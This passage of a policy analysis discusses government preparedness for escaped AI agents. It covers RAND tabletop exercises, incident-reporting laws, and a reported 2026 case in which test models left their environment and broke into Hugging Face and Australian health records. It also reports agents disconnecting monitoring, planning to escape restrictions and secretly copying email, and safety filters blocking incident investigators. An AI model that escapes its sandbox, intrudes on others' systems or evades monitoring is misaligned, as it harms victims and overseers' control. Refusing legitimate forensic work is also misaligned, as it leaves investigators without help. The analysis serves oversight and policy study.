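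In this scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The model has not escaped, since people direct the attacks throughout and the developer can still change the model or cut off customers. The government has publicly backed and funded the developer, which complicates matters. In the second turn, a competitor appears with the same capabilities and few safety limits. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it, and the government loses the leverage it had over FlowGPT.

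That second turn comes fairly close to an escape, because no company can recall the copies. The remaining difference is that criminals direct them, whereas an escaped model would act on its own. Police can arrest criminals, and criminals can lose interest or run out of money, but an escaped model might do neither.

The players also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. In an escape, that would matter for reporting as well as for shutdowns. A company can't easily know when to alert a government that hasn't decided which events it wants reported.

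Players relied on the developer's own, possibly biased, assessment of FlowGPT's risks. An escape would probably increase this reliance, because the only evidence of a quiet escape may be in the developer's logs, whereas FlowGPT's victims could show investigators the attacks.

There was also a reluctance to act against a national champion, because doing so meant admitting a failure of oversight and accepting the political and economic damage of confronting a strategic asset. A government that had staked its AI policy on one company would face the same problem if that company's model escaped. The effect on reporting is less clear. A favoured company might alert the government early because it expects help, or late because it expects forgiveness.

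As one remedy, the players discussed having developers share information with government in a structured way, with public funding and procurement as leverage. For instance, a ministry that buys AI could require in its contract that the supplier call the ministry within a day of losing control of any model. This needs no new law, but it binds only companies that want the contract, and the developer of the open-weight rival might want nothing from the government.

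Once players had information, they found it more useful to give specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations than to issue broad warnings or stay silent. They were less sure whether to share intelligence about the threat with only a few trusted allies or with many countries, including potential adversaries.

### Who knew what in July 2026

By the time RAND published these findings, OpenAI's models had reached the internet from a test environment. Ten days later they broke into Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

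The dates come mainly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's August technical report, and Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* describes an earlier warning sign, and CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reports the White House's first public confirmation.

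| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Models under test at OpenAI reach the open internet | An internal OpenAI team | Metz and Stone |
| About 9 July | An agent tries to leave its test environment | Apparently nobody | The Straits Times |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion within days | The Straits Times; Hugging Face |
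| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | The authorities and the public, but not whose model it was | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Neither company sees the connection | OpenAI |
| 19 July | A security alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
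| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and calls the company | Both companies | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public | The Straits Times |
| 23 July | A White House official says Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, has had a briefing | The White House, by this date at the latest | CNA |

An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name any when asked. OpenAI's own report a month later matches the account on the main point, that the two companies first connected their investigations on about 20 July.

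OpenAI took a week from the end of the Hugging Face break-in to realise that its own models might be responsible, and then one day to say so publicly. A promise to tell the US government within an hour of finding out would have changed very little, because OpenAI did not suspect its models until 20 July.

OpenAI had information it could have reported in May. Metz and Stone report that an OpenAI team saw the models reach the internet more than six weeks before the break-in, and that the company now accepts some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The models had also begun to find Hugging Face credentials around that time, though OpenAI thinks this was unrelated to the later attack.

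Hugging Face could say only that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it did not know which model was responsible. If OpenAI had reported the May episode to a government office, and Hugging Face's complaint had reached the same office on 16 July, an official with both reports would have had an obvious reason to call OpenAI. This is probably the best argument from the incident for a central reporting office, but it depends on companies reporting events that have not yet hurt anyone.

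The clean-up was also unfinished when OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident. Its technical report describes agents gaining extensive control over parts of OpenAI's research systems as late as 19 July. The company had shut down all work involving that family of models by 23 July, but then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. An official briefed on 21 July would have needed another briefing at the end of the month.

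### What the US government heard

Hugging Face seems to have reached the US government first. According to Reuters' sources, it had already called the FBI when OpenAI got in touch.

OpenAI's own contact with the government is harder to date. In a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, an unnamed person said the company had been in touch with the US government since learning of the breach. A spokesperson said the company had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities and had been transparent with them. Neither named an agency or gave a date. The technical report's account of the initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two independent research groups and the affected companies, but no government.

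That omission is weak evidence, since a company may leave such calls out of a technical document, and the White House briefing shows that the information reached the government somehow. But nobody has said publicly whether officials learned of OpenAI's role before everyone else did.

It is easier to judge what governments would have heard in those first days, because OpenAI's public account changed. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as an "even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said this was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The distinction would matter to an official deciding whether to hold up a product launch. Accounts also differ on how many models were in the attack, with three according to Bloomberg's source and two according to the August report.

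The July post also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had caught the break-in several days earlier. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the post didn't say what data the models had reached or how long they had access. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating.

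First accounts of a cyberattack are often wrong, even when given in good faith. But a cabinet meeting on 22 July would have based its decisions on a description the developer later corrected. The officials playing against FlowGPT worried about this problem.

Hugging Face, though it was the victim of the hack, had to ask OpenAI for the agents' records. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, flew to San Francisco and asked the company to publish them so that researchers everywhere could study them, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. OpenAI did arrange for two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review how the models had behaved. A government agency without a warrant would have been in much the same position, dependent on what OpenAI agreed to hand over.

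Hugging Face had another problem that a government could easily share. Its investigators first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish studying an attack from planning one. Hugging Face switched to an openly available model on its own machines. A useful call from a developer would therefore include an offer of unfiltered access for the investigators, which OpenAI gave Hugging Face only after the two companies were in contact.

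### Australia's Medicare records

In the Hugging Face case the victim raised the alarm, but the Australian government seems not to have known about the breach of its health data portal until OpenAI told it. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'*, drawing on The Atlantic, says OpenAI's models got into records of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and tried to enter databases at three or more other agencies.

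OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably never have found out about the break-in if the company hadn't admitted it. This account comes from the Western Journal, a partisan American site and a poor source for the details. It gives no dates for the break-in, OpenAI's discovery of it or the notice to Canberra, so it is unclear how long Australia waited, or whether OpenAI was slow to detect the break-in or to report it.

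Kwon's remark supports both sides of the argument over reporting. OpenAI came forward, as people who favour voluntary contact say companies will. But a government is in a very weak position if it learns of an intrusion into its own health records only because a foreign company chose to mention it, and the next company may choose not to.

The two cases show that the European players were right to fear depending on the developer. They also show that a developer can know as little as everyone else for a week, which the FlowGPT scenario didn't cover. They don't show that OpenAI hid either incident from a government. They also don't test whether ministers would act against a national champion, because no cabinet had to make that choice. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without government help, and there is no public sign that a copy of either model kept running outside OpenAI's control. It remains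 unknown how a developer would behave with a copy still at large and its reputation at stake.

Quick detection is possible under some conditions. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so it had more reason to watch the connection than OpenAI, which believed its test environment was closed.

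### What the reporting laws cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. An incident must fit one of four descriptions:

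1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

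A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows California's definitions closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

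In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice for these models sets specific deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to make a first report of serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A model copying its own weights out of the company's systems counts as a cybersecurity breach. The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

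The last column below shows how many copies of an escaped model would exist at each deadline if the developer discovered the escape when there was only one copy and the number doubled every day. Daily doubling is the middle rate used earlier to illustrate a missed copy.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|
| California or New York, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 2 |
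| EU Code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 4 |
| New York, other critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 8 |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach or self-copying | 5 days | 32 |
| California, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 32,768 |

A real model might spread far more slowly, but if copies were multiplying, a report filed at California's 15-day deadline could arrive too late to help anyone find them all. The deadline makes more sense for an incident that is over.

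#### Testing the definitions

The Hugging Face break-in led members of Congress to propose a federal kill switch, but it may not have been reportable under California's law, the main American law on reporting such incidents. Nobody was injured, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the law's description involving deception could apply. Reuters' sources described earlier tests in which someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems, and notes in which an agent had explained how to get free of OpenAI's restrictions, but Reuters couldn't establish a link to the break-in. OpenAI could also argue that the incident happened during a test of hacking, though that test may not have been "designed" to bring out deception of OpenAI itself.

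The EU's rules fit better, since a break-in at another company's platform looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting five days from 20 July, a report would have been due by 25 July. But the AI Act mainly governs models on the market, and the model that carried out most of the break-in had never been released there. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale, although OpenAI was testing it with fewer safeguards than the version its customers used. If OpenAI had wanted to avoid reporting, it could have argued that the rules did not apply.

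The quiet escape imagined earlier, in which a model rents machines in Virginia and does odd jobs, shows the same gap. Under California's third description, the developer would not have to report losing control of the model until somebody got hurt. The deception clause might apply if the model had hidden its departure and the developer thought the danger had materially increased. Under the EU Code, the copying itself could be enough to require a report, which is the more sensible rule for an escape.

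None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI notice sooner. They begin when the company discovers the incident or its model's part in it, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring. Lawmakers could correct this by penalising developers for failing to monitor as well as for failing to report. A provision already in SB 53 might help. It requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. An official who read one closely could ask how the company would know if a model under test had reached the internet.

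Reports may also fail to reach the government affected. A developer that told California about an intrusion in Canberra would have met its duty under California law, but Australia might still not be told. Federal law could also displace the state rules, as the Senate draft described earlier would do. Unless Congress replaced them with its own reporting duty, American developers would again decide for themselves whether to report.

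### Calls and compulsory reports

Defenders of voluntary contact say it is faster and more candid. An engineer who knows someone at an agency can pass on an unconfirmed suspicion immediately, even on a weekend. Under a legal duty to report, the same engineer may have to wait while lawyers decide whether the event meets the definition of a reportable incident. The company may then disclose as little as the law permits, because anything in the report could support a fine. A company with 15 days to report may also use all 15.

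OpenAI's behaviour after 20 July gives them some support. It publicly disclosed the incident 14 days before California's deadline would have expired, and it may not have had to report it at all. Companies have since voluntarily disclosed less dramatic events. Hindustan Times lists four incidents Anthropic disclosed between July and September, including one in which a model reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's and deleted records there. On 18 November OpenAI described an agent that, a few weeks earlier, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and no plausible reporting law would have covered the incident.

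The claim about candour is weaker. Lawyers were involved in July even though no reporting duty had brought them in. According to OpenAI's report, outside counsel took part, and CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist them. The company was also preparing for a possible stock market listing, as The Straits Times notes, which gave it a strong reason to be careful about what it told anyone.

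People who want a legal duty to report escapes argue that competition will discourage companies from reporting voluntarily. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, the group behind the self-copying tests, told Reuters "There has to be government oversight" because security wouldn't happen otherwise. He was talking about security in general, but the reasoning applies to reporting. A company that admits to an escape loses customers and time, while a rival that hides one loses nothing unless somebody finds out. A duty that binds both would remove the honest company's disadvantage. RAND's players hoped for close partnerships with AI companies, but these would work best with the companies most willing to report without a legal duty.

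The more serious problem with compelling developers to report incidents is the number of reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or about 340 in total. An office that received all of them would need a large staff just to find the one that mattered. Requiring reports only for incidents that cause deaths or billion-dollar losses would solve that problem, but it would also exclude the Hugging Face incident.

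A better compromise would require a quick call first and a written account later. Developers could have to call within a day if a copy of a model was running outside their control or if agents were acting on someone else's systems without permission, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The written account could follow in two weeks. To protect candour, the law could bar officials from basing a fine on the first call. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists can't use that law to obtain a company's description of a failure.

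Developers would also need a way to report that they aren't sure. The Eurasia Review article, written about military systems, distinguishes evidence that an AI exceeded its authority from evidence that nobody could contain it in time. It treats missing or unreliable records as a separate condition, in which control is "unverified". On 19 July OpenAI had an alert it could not explain. A form with a box for unverified control would have let it report the alert that day. The article also argues that a model's account of its own behaviour can't settle the matter, so the report should rest on logs the model could not have altered.

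Some governments have focused on the stage before release. In September 2026 the Finnish President and the Norwegian Prime Minister called for mandatory testing and a legal ban on models that fail. Such tests could keep a dangerous product off the market, but they would have done little about the Hugging Face incident, because the main model was never meant for release and the trouble started during a test.

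### The companies' own exercises

Axios reported in October 2026 that developers have also begun to rehearse. In the full text, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), executives imagine a catastrophe that might begin with an escape, in which a swarm of agents breaks out of an internal test environment, or with someone finding an unexpected way to misuse an existing model.

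Developers' planning seems to focus much more on the political aftermath than on first notifying the government. Executives expect a revolt by the public and politicians, and they want to influence the laws that Washington would turn to afterwards. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* described the planning more broadly, saying that teams at the company work through a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months, which is a good reason to rehearse, although the timing is only their opinion.

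Axios doesn't say that any government official takes part in the companies' rehearsals, though officials may attend sessions that nobody has described. It describes members of Congress as people the companies hope to educate. The Western Journal's headline says the executives are preparing "together", but the Axios text doesn't say that the companies rehearse with each other. CISA's June 2024 exercise did bring AI companies and federal agencies together, but they rehearsed an attack on an AI system rather than an escape by one. Participants told Axios at the time that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

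RAND's players have to imagine what the developer would tell them, while developers have to guess how the government would use that information. A joint exercise could reproduce the weekend of 18 July. One group, playing the company, would receive an alert it can't explain. Another, playing the FBI, would already have a complaint from a victim that doesn't know who attacked it. The organisers wouldn't tell either group about the other, and would measure how long the two took to share what they knew.

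## How much the exercises can show

Even a joint exercise for companies and the FBI would rehearse an invented crisis, and people disagree about how much that can teach. Defenders think the exercises reveal which judgements officials' decisions depend on and which tools officials lack, at a time when there are hardly any real emergencies to study. Critics think that whoever writes the scenario largely determines the conclusion.

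### The case for playing

AGI doesn't exist yet, and experts disagree about what would count as AGI, so nobody can collect data on how governments respond to it. Smith and colleagues argue that a game can still help researchers explore a policy problem when they don't know which factors matter or how those factors relate. They cite "What Can You Learn from a Game?", a 1996 book chapter by Edward Parson, a Harvard policy researcher who had run simulated negotiations on climate change.

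Parson's chapter supports a fairly modest use of games. According to the blog post *Parson* (2007), he thought games were unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can rarely repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He also doubted they could teach decision-makers the essence of a complicated problem. He valued them most for prompting new ideas, and saw some promise in using them to combine technical knowledge with political and economic knowledge.

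Parson's working paper *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996) compares games with formal models and expert panels. A model is limited to the questions its builders put into it, and a panel that reports to politicians tends to stay with options already on the agenda. Games do better when nobody is sure what the problem is or how other parties will react. In one of his examples, a crisis game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much usable jet fuel as people had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene.

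This is a good example of what a game can contribute, because someone could check the result by counting the kerosene, without having to trust the game. RAND's players doubted that the government could shut down dangerous machines selectively, and officials can check that too, by trying to list the machines and telephone their owners. Schwabe (1994) likewise says in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming "is not a solution method" and that a good game produces understanding.

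### The scenario's author

Critics of such exercises have alarming precedents. Parson cites rigged Japanese naval war games that misled senior decision-makers into authorising the battle of Midway. He also cites a US Air Force game whose director concluded that the United States could use nuclear weapons selectively to force concessions from the Soviet Union without starting a general nuclear war.

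The designers of RAND's exercise had a great deal of influence over its results, though nothing suggests that they rigged it. They chose the crisis and the courses of action that players discussed. They also set out to identify missing capabilities and playbooks. An exercise built around that aim will produce a list of them almost whatever the players say, so it would have been difficult for this one to show that the government was ready.

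The designers also controlled the story more tightly than war-game designers would. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses the war-gaming specialist Peter Perla's definition of a war game, in which players representing opposing sides affect the course of events and are affected by it. In RAND's exercise, the players responded to events but did not affect their course. Rubel considers war gaming inherently a research method, but he means games in which a bad decision can have bad consequences.

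A scenario doesn't determine everything players conclude from it. RAND's scenario left the culprit unknown, but the players worked out that the right responses to different suspects would conflict. Parson adds that when an idea comes up in a game, people can ask why it seemed persuasive and what would have weakened it. Readers of the Robot Insurgency report can only partly do this, because it summarises the players' conclusions and gives little of the argument behind them.

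Comparing scenarios is another way to test the objection. In RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Shenk and colleagues report that the 119 participants across ten runs gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Robot Insurgency, which opens with a mysterious cyberattack, produced calls for faster attribution of cyberattacks. Both results closely match their scenarios, as critics would expect.

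Other requests depended less on the scenario. According to Girven, players in Two Moonshots, which is about a race with China, wanted rapid analysis of AI threats and a better way for the government to work with leading AI companies. Players in Robot Insurgency, which is about uncontrolled agents, wanted both too. These are probably the most reliable findings in the series, but they aren't independent, because the same organisation designed both exercises and looked for missing capabilities in each.

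### Small groups of invited people

Four runs of Robot Insurgency are too few to show that a point raised in all of them is almost universal. A point that would come up in 47 per cent of all comparable groups would still come up in all four runs about one time in twenty. By the same standard, a point raised in ten runs out of ten would come up in at least 74 per cent of comparable groups, and a point raised in 43 out of 43 in at least 93 per cent.

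These figures overstate how much the exercises can show, because they are calculated as if organisers had drawn the groups at random. RAND began with officials whose current or last office had significant involvement in AI policy. It then added people from agencies with national security interests that AGI might affect, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by invitees or RAND's AI specialists. It chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI. Officials who found the subject far-fetched were less likely to be invited and perhaps less likely to accept.

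Defenders can reply that a real Principals Committee wouldn't be a random sample either, and that a game needs people who know the subject. Parson thinks a game's insights are likely to be only as good as its participants. RAND deliberately mixed technical experts with policymakers who had no technical background. This is a good answer if the purpose is to collect ideas, since one experienced deputy secretary may think of something that a hundred random officials would miss. But it doesn't justify using the report as a survey of what American officials believe.

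Parson warns that players who already hold posts in a field may play to strengthen positions they take outside the game, or may withhold what they know. For example, an official whose agency wants more money for cyber defence has a reason to argue in front of colleagues that the country needs more of it. RAND's sessions provided no way to tell whether players were doing this or giving their sincere judgement.

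### The organisers' notes

RAND designed the exercise, and its own analysts decided from the notes which judgements had mattered most. Two RAND colleagues reviewed the report. It contains no transcript, so an outsider can't check whether another reader of the notes would have identified the same seven issues.

In RAND's favour, Smith and colleagues describe this procedure openly and often state how many runs a point came up in. They also report that players never agreed on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Publishing a full transcript might make officials less willing to speak freely. But RAND could have two analysts, one of them an outsider who hadn't watched the session, classify anonymised notes separately, and then publish how often they agreed. This would cost little and reveal nobody's identity.

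It is also hard to know how typical the published sessions are. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says on its web page that it has run hundreds of simulations, and the reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift cover 20 of them. Readers can't tell from these three reports whether the other sessions went much the same way or whether some groups found the crisis easy to handle.

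### A certain escape and free tools

Players can't reject the premise that AI agents have escaped, so their decisions don't show how likely an escape is. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large. They acknowledge that it is unclear how the risk would arise. Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness rather than prediction, and an exercise can help people prepare even if they don't know how likely an escape is.

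That reply justifies holding the exercise, but not every purchase the players recommend. Whether a country should pay for backup systems depends partly on how likely it is to need them. A committee that has just spent two hours on a scenario in which the worst has happened is badly placed to judge that likelihood. Parson warns that the vividness of games can make people too confident in the lessons they draw, although he notes that vivid historical events have the same effect.

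Players also paid nothing for the backup systems and other capabilities they asked for. RAND could reply that a first exercise should produce a long list for later ones to rank. Smith and colleagues say that future runs could help identify which capabilities would be most important. Until then, the order of the list is weak evidence of which capabilities matter most, and its length is even less informative.

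*Intelligence Rising*, the role-play about AI competition, shows one way to make players choose between priorities. Each team has a budget and may take only two policy actions per turn, so a government that uses one for cyber defence has one left for diplomacy. RAND could similarly give its committee a fixed sum and ask it to buy some of the seven capabilities. The capabilities the players chose would be much more informative than the full list.

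### Who pays

RAND began the Robot Insurgency research on its own initiative and paid for it from operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues name donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several are well known for funding work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

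No public evidence contradicts that statement, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Donors can influence research without changing its conclusions by choosing which questions to pay for. If the money goes to people who already think an escaped model is a serious danger, they will write scenarios about escaped models. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* say that one of its two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The Long Term Future Fund first funded their research and a private donation followed, though they ran about half of the games without pay.

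Concern about a danger is also a normal reason to rehearse for it, as with pandemic exercises. The objection applies most to claims about how likely or severe an escape would be, and least to findings that a hostile reader can check, such as whether the government has a list of data centres. Organisers could answer much of it by asking a sceptic to help write the scenario and to publish a dissent if the final report claimed too much.

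### A person playing a superhuman AI

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person plays the AI. One person who played this role thought a real superintelligence would have better plans than his. A win for the humans therefore shows little about whether they could beat a real superintelligence. A loss seems more informative, since a side that loses to an ordinary person would presumably also lose to something far cleverer.

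Even a defeat depends on the facilitator, who rules on whether the AI's actions succeed. A facilitator who believes that a superintelligence can talk its way into any data centre may let the player do so, and the humans then lose because of that belief. RAND has nobody play the AI, but its writers had to make the same kind of guess when they decided what the agents would achieve.

Defenders can fairly say that these exercises are mainly about people. Officials' confusion over whom to call and what they are allowed to order is real even if the AI is unconvincing. On this view, an exercise about a model of roughly human ability would lose little, and a person could play that model well.

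### What 43 games added

*Intelligence Rising* offers the best evidence on what repeating an exercise can show. Two teams represent states and two represent technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose their actions without seeing the others' choices, and a facilitator works out the results. Teams also divide their research effort across a "technology tree", the designers' chart of which AI advances depend on which others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. A specialist led the three senior facilitators through a structured process to record what they had learned.

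Over so many games, the facilitators could see which patterns recurred with different players. Teams often stole model weights or algorithmic secrets, sometimes surprising a rival that had neglected security until late in the game. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Players from technical backgrounds tended to focus on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business tended to focus on governance or markets. Players' backgrounds may therefore partly explain the differences between the four groups in RAND's exercise, since one group consisted entirely of government people and another almost entirely of analysts.

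Repeating a game can't correct an error built into every run. Players usually worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns, and about catastrophe later. They may have been learning something about AI, but the game's technology tree also led to ever more powerful systems, which would probably shift anyone's attention towards catastrophe. Similarly, pausing development before AGI often prevented disaster, but a facilitator decided what happened after the pause. If the facilitators overestimate how well pauses work, all 43 games will contain the same mistake.

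Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge much of this. The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the study, and they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Their players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. The facilitators believe playing can greatly change what people think about AI, but they present this as an impression from talking to players. Separate research using surveys and interviews was still under way. They also suspect that players' own biases, or a cynical attempt to gain influence, may explain why so many games have a safety champion.

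They could compare their game with later events, a check that RAND's exercise lacks. They had made AI advance faster than they expected, partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end, and the faster pace proved more accurate. They judged that the technology tree from 2020 also held up reasonably well to 2024. But the game concentrated on large firms such as Microsoft and Alphabet, while start-ups produced many of the most innovative systems. A game that gets the speed of the technology right can therefore still be wrong about who will be making it, and that error would matter a great deal to an official deciding which companies to call.

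Some of the facilitators' recommendations go well beyond what games can support. They urge governments to assess nationalisation of AI development early, so that leaders have it as an option at short notice. This is a political judgement they formed after watching many simulated AI races. It may be prudent, but running more races would not test it. Their request that other teams build and run their own games is easier to accept. If designers with different politics and rules kept seeing the same patterns, those patterns would be much harder to dismiss.

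### A stronger design

In its October 2025 report, RAND said it would run Robot Insurgency again with more carefully developed courses of action and plans. It mentioned rapid attribution and ready-made playbooks only as possibilities. RAND does not appear to have published a repeat by December 2026, though it may have held the new sessions without writing them up. Viral Uplift, published in April, is a different scenario.

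A repeat that tested either of these additions would be a different kind of game from the first four runs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe gaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels's classification, in which "system exploration" games draw out how experts think a problem works, while "alternative conditions" games change the circumstances and compare the decisions. The original Robot Insurgency was a system exploration game. To find out whether a playbook helps, RAND would need an alternative conditions game that uses the same scenario, word for word, in every run. RAND adjusted the story and the options between runs in the first series, which is sensible when exploring but makes a comparison almost worthless.

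RAND could give a playbook to half the groups, chosen by lot, and record whether each group agreed on which data centres to isolate and who would give the order. With four groups, the clearest result would be that both groups with the playbook agreed and neither of the others did. If the playbook made no difference and two groups were going to agree anyway, chance would produce that result one time in six. With eight groups, four of which were going to agree anyway, chance would produce the equivalent result one time in 70. Eight groups of RAND's usual size would need between 80 and 128 players, about as many as took part in Viral Uplift. The groups without a playbook should receive a background paper of similar length, so that all the groups have about the same amount to read.

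RAND could vary the crisis in the same way. Some groups could face a human attacker who looked like an escaped model, to test how readily officials blame AI. Others could face agents that held only a few dozen data centres, to test whether players still thought an effective response nearly impossible.

Piloting all these versions with officials would take too long, but software could do some of it. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a language model playing HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which players draw a random AI incident and then random complications. A game may take a small human group 20 minutes or more, but the simulation takes less than a minute. Organisers could run hundreds of versions of a scenario overnight and look for details that change the outcome. They shouldn't treat the results as a forecast of what officials would do, because a model doesn't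 have to protect a department or a career.

Serving government lawyers should also take part, with the power to tell the committee that it can't lawfully give an order. Legal authority is not among the seven capabilities in the Robot Insurgency report, but that list covers only what players asked for, and they may have forgotten to ask for it. Two hours would probably be too short, because the committee would need time to find an alternative to an order the lawyers ruled out.

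Finally, players should write down forecasts before they hear the scenario. They could estimate the chance of such an attack within five years, and how many data centres the government could isolate in a day. Asking them again afterwards would show how much a vivid two-hour exercise had changed their estimates, and later events would show whose forecasts were accurate. If RAND's players had estimated in spring 2025 how likely AI agents were to break into another company by the end of 2026, RAND could already score their answers against the attack on Hugging Face.

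Each player could also predict privately, before the discussion, what the committee would recommend. If most predicted correctly, a questionnaire could have produced the same recommendations for much less money. If they were often wrong, the discussion had changed their minds or revealed something they hadn't known, and the organisers could check the notes to find out what.
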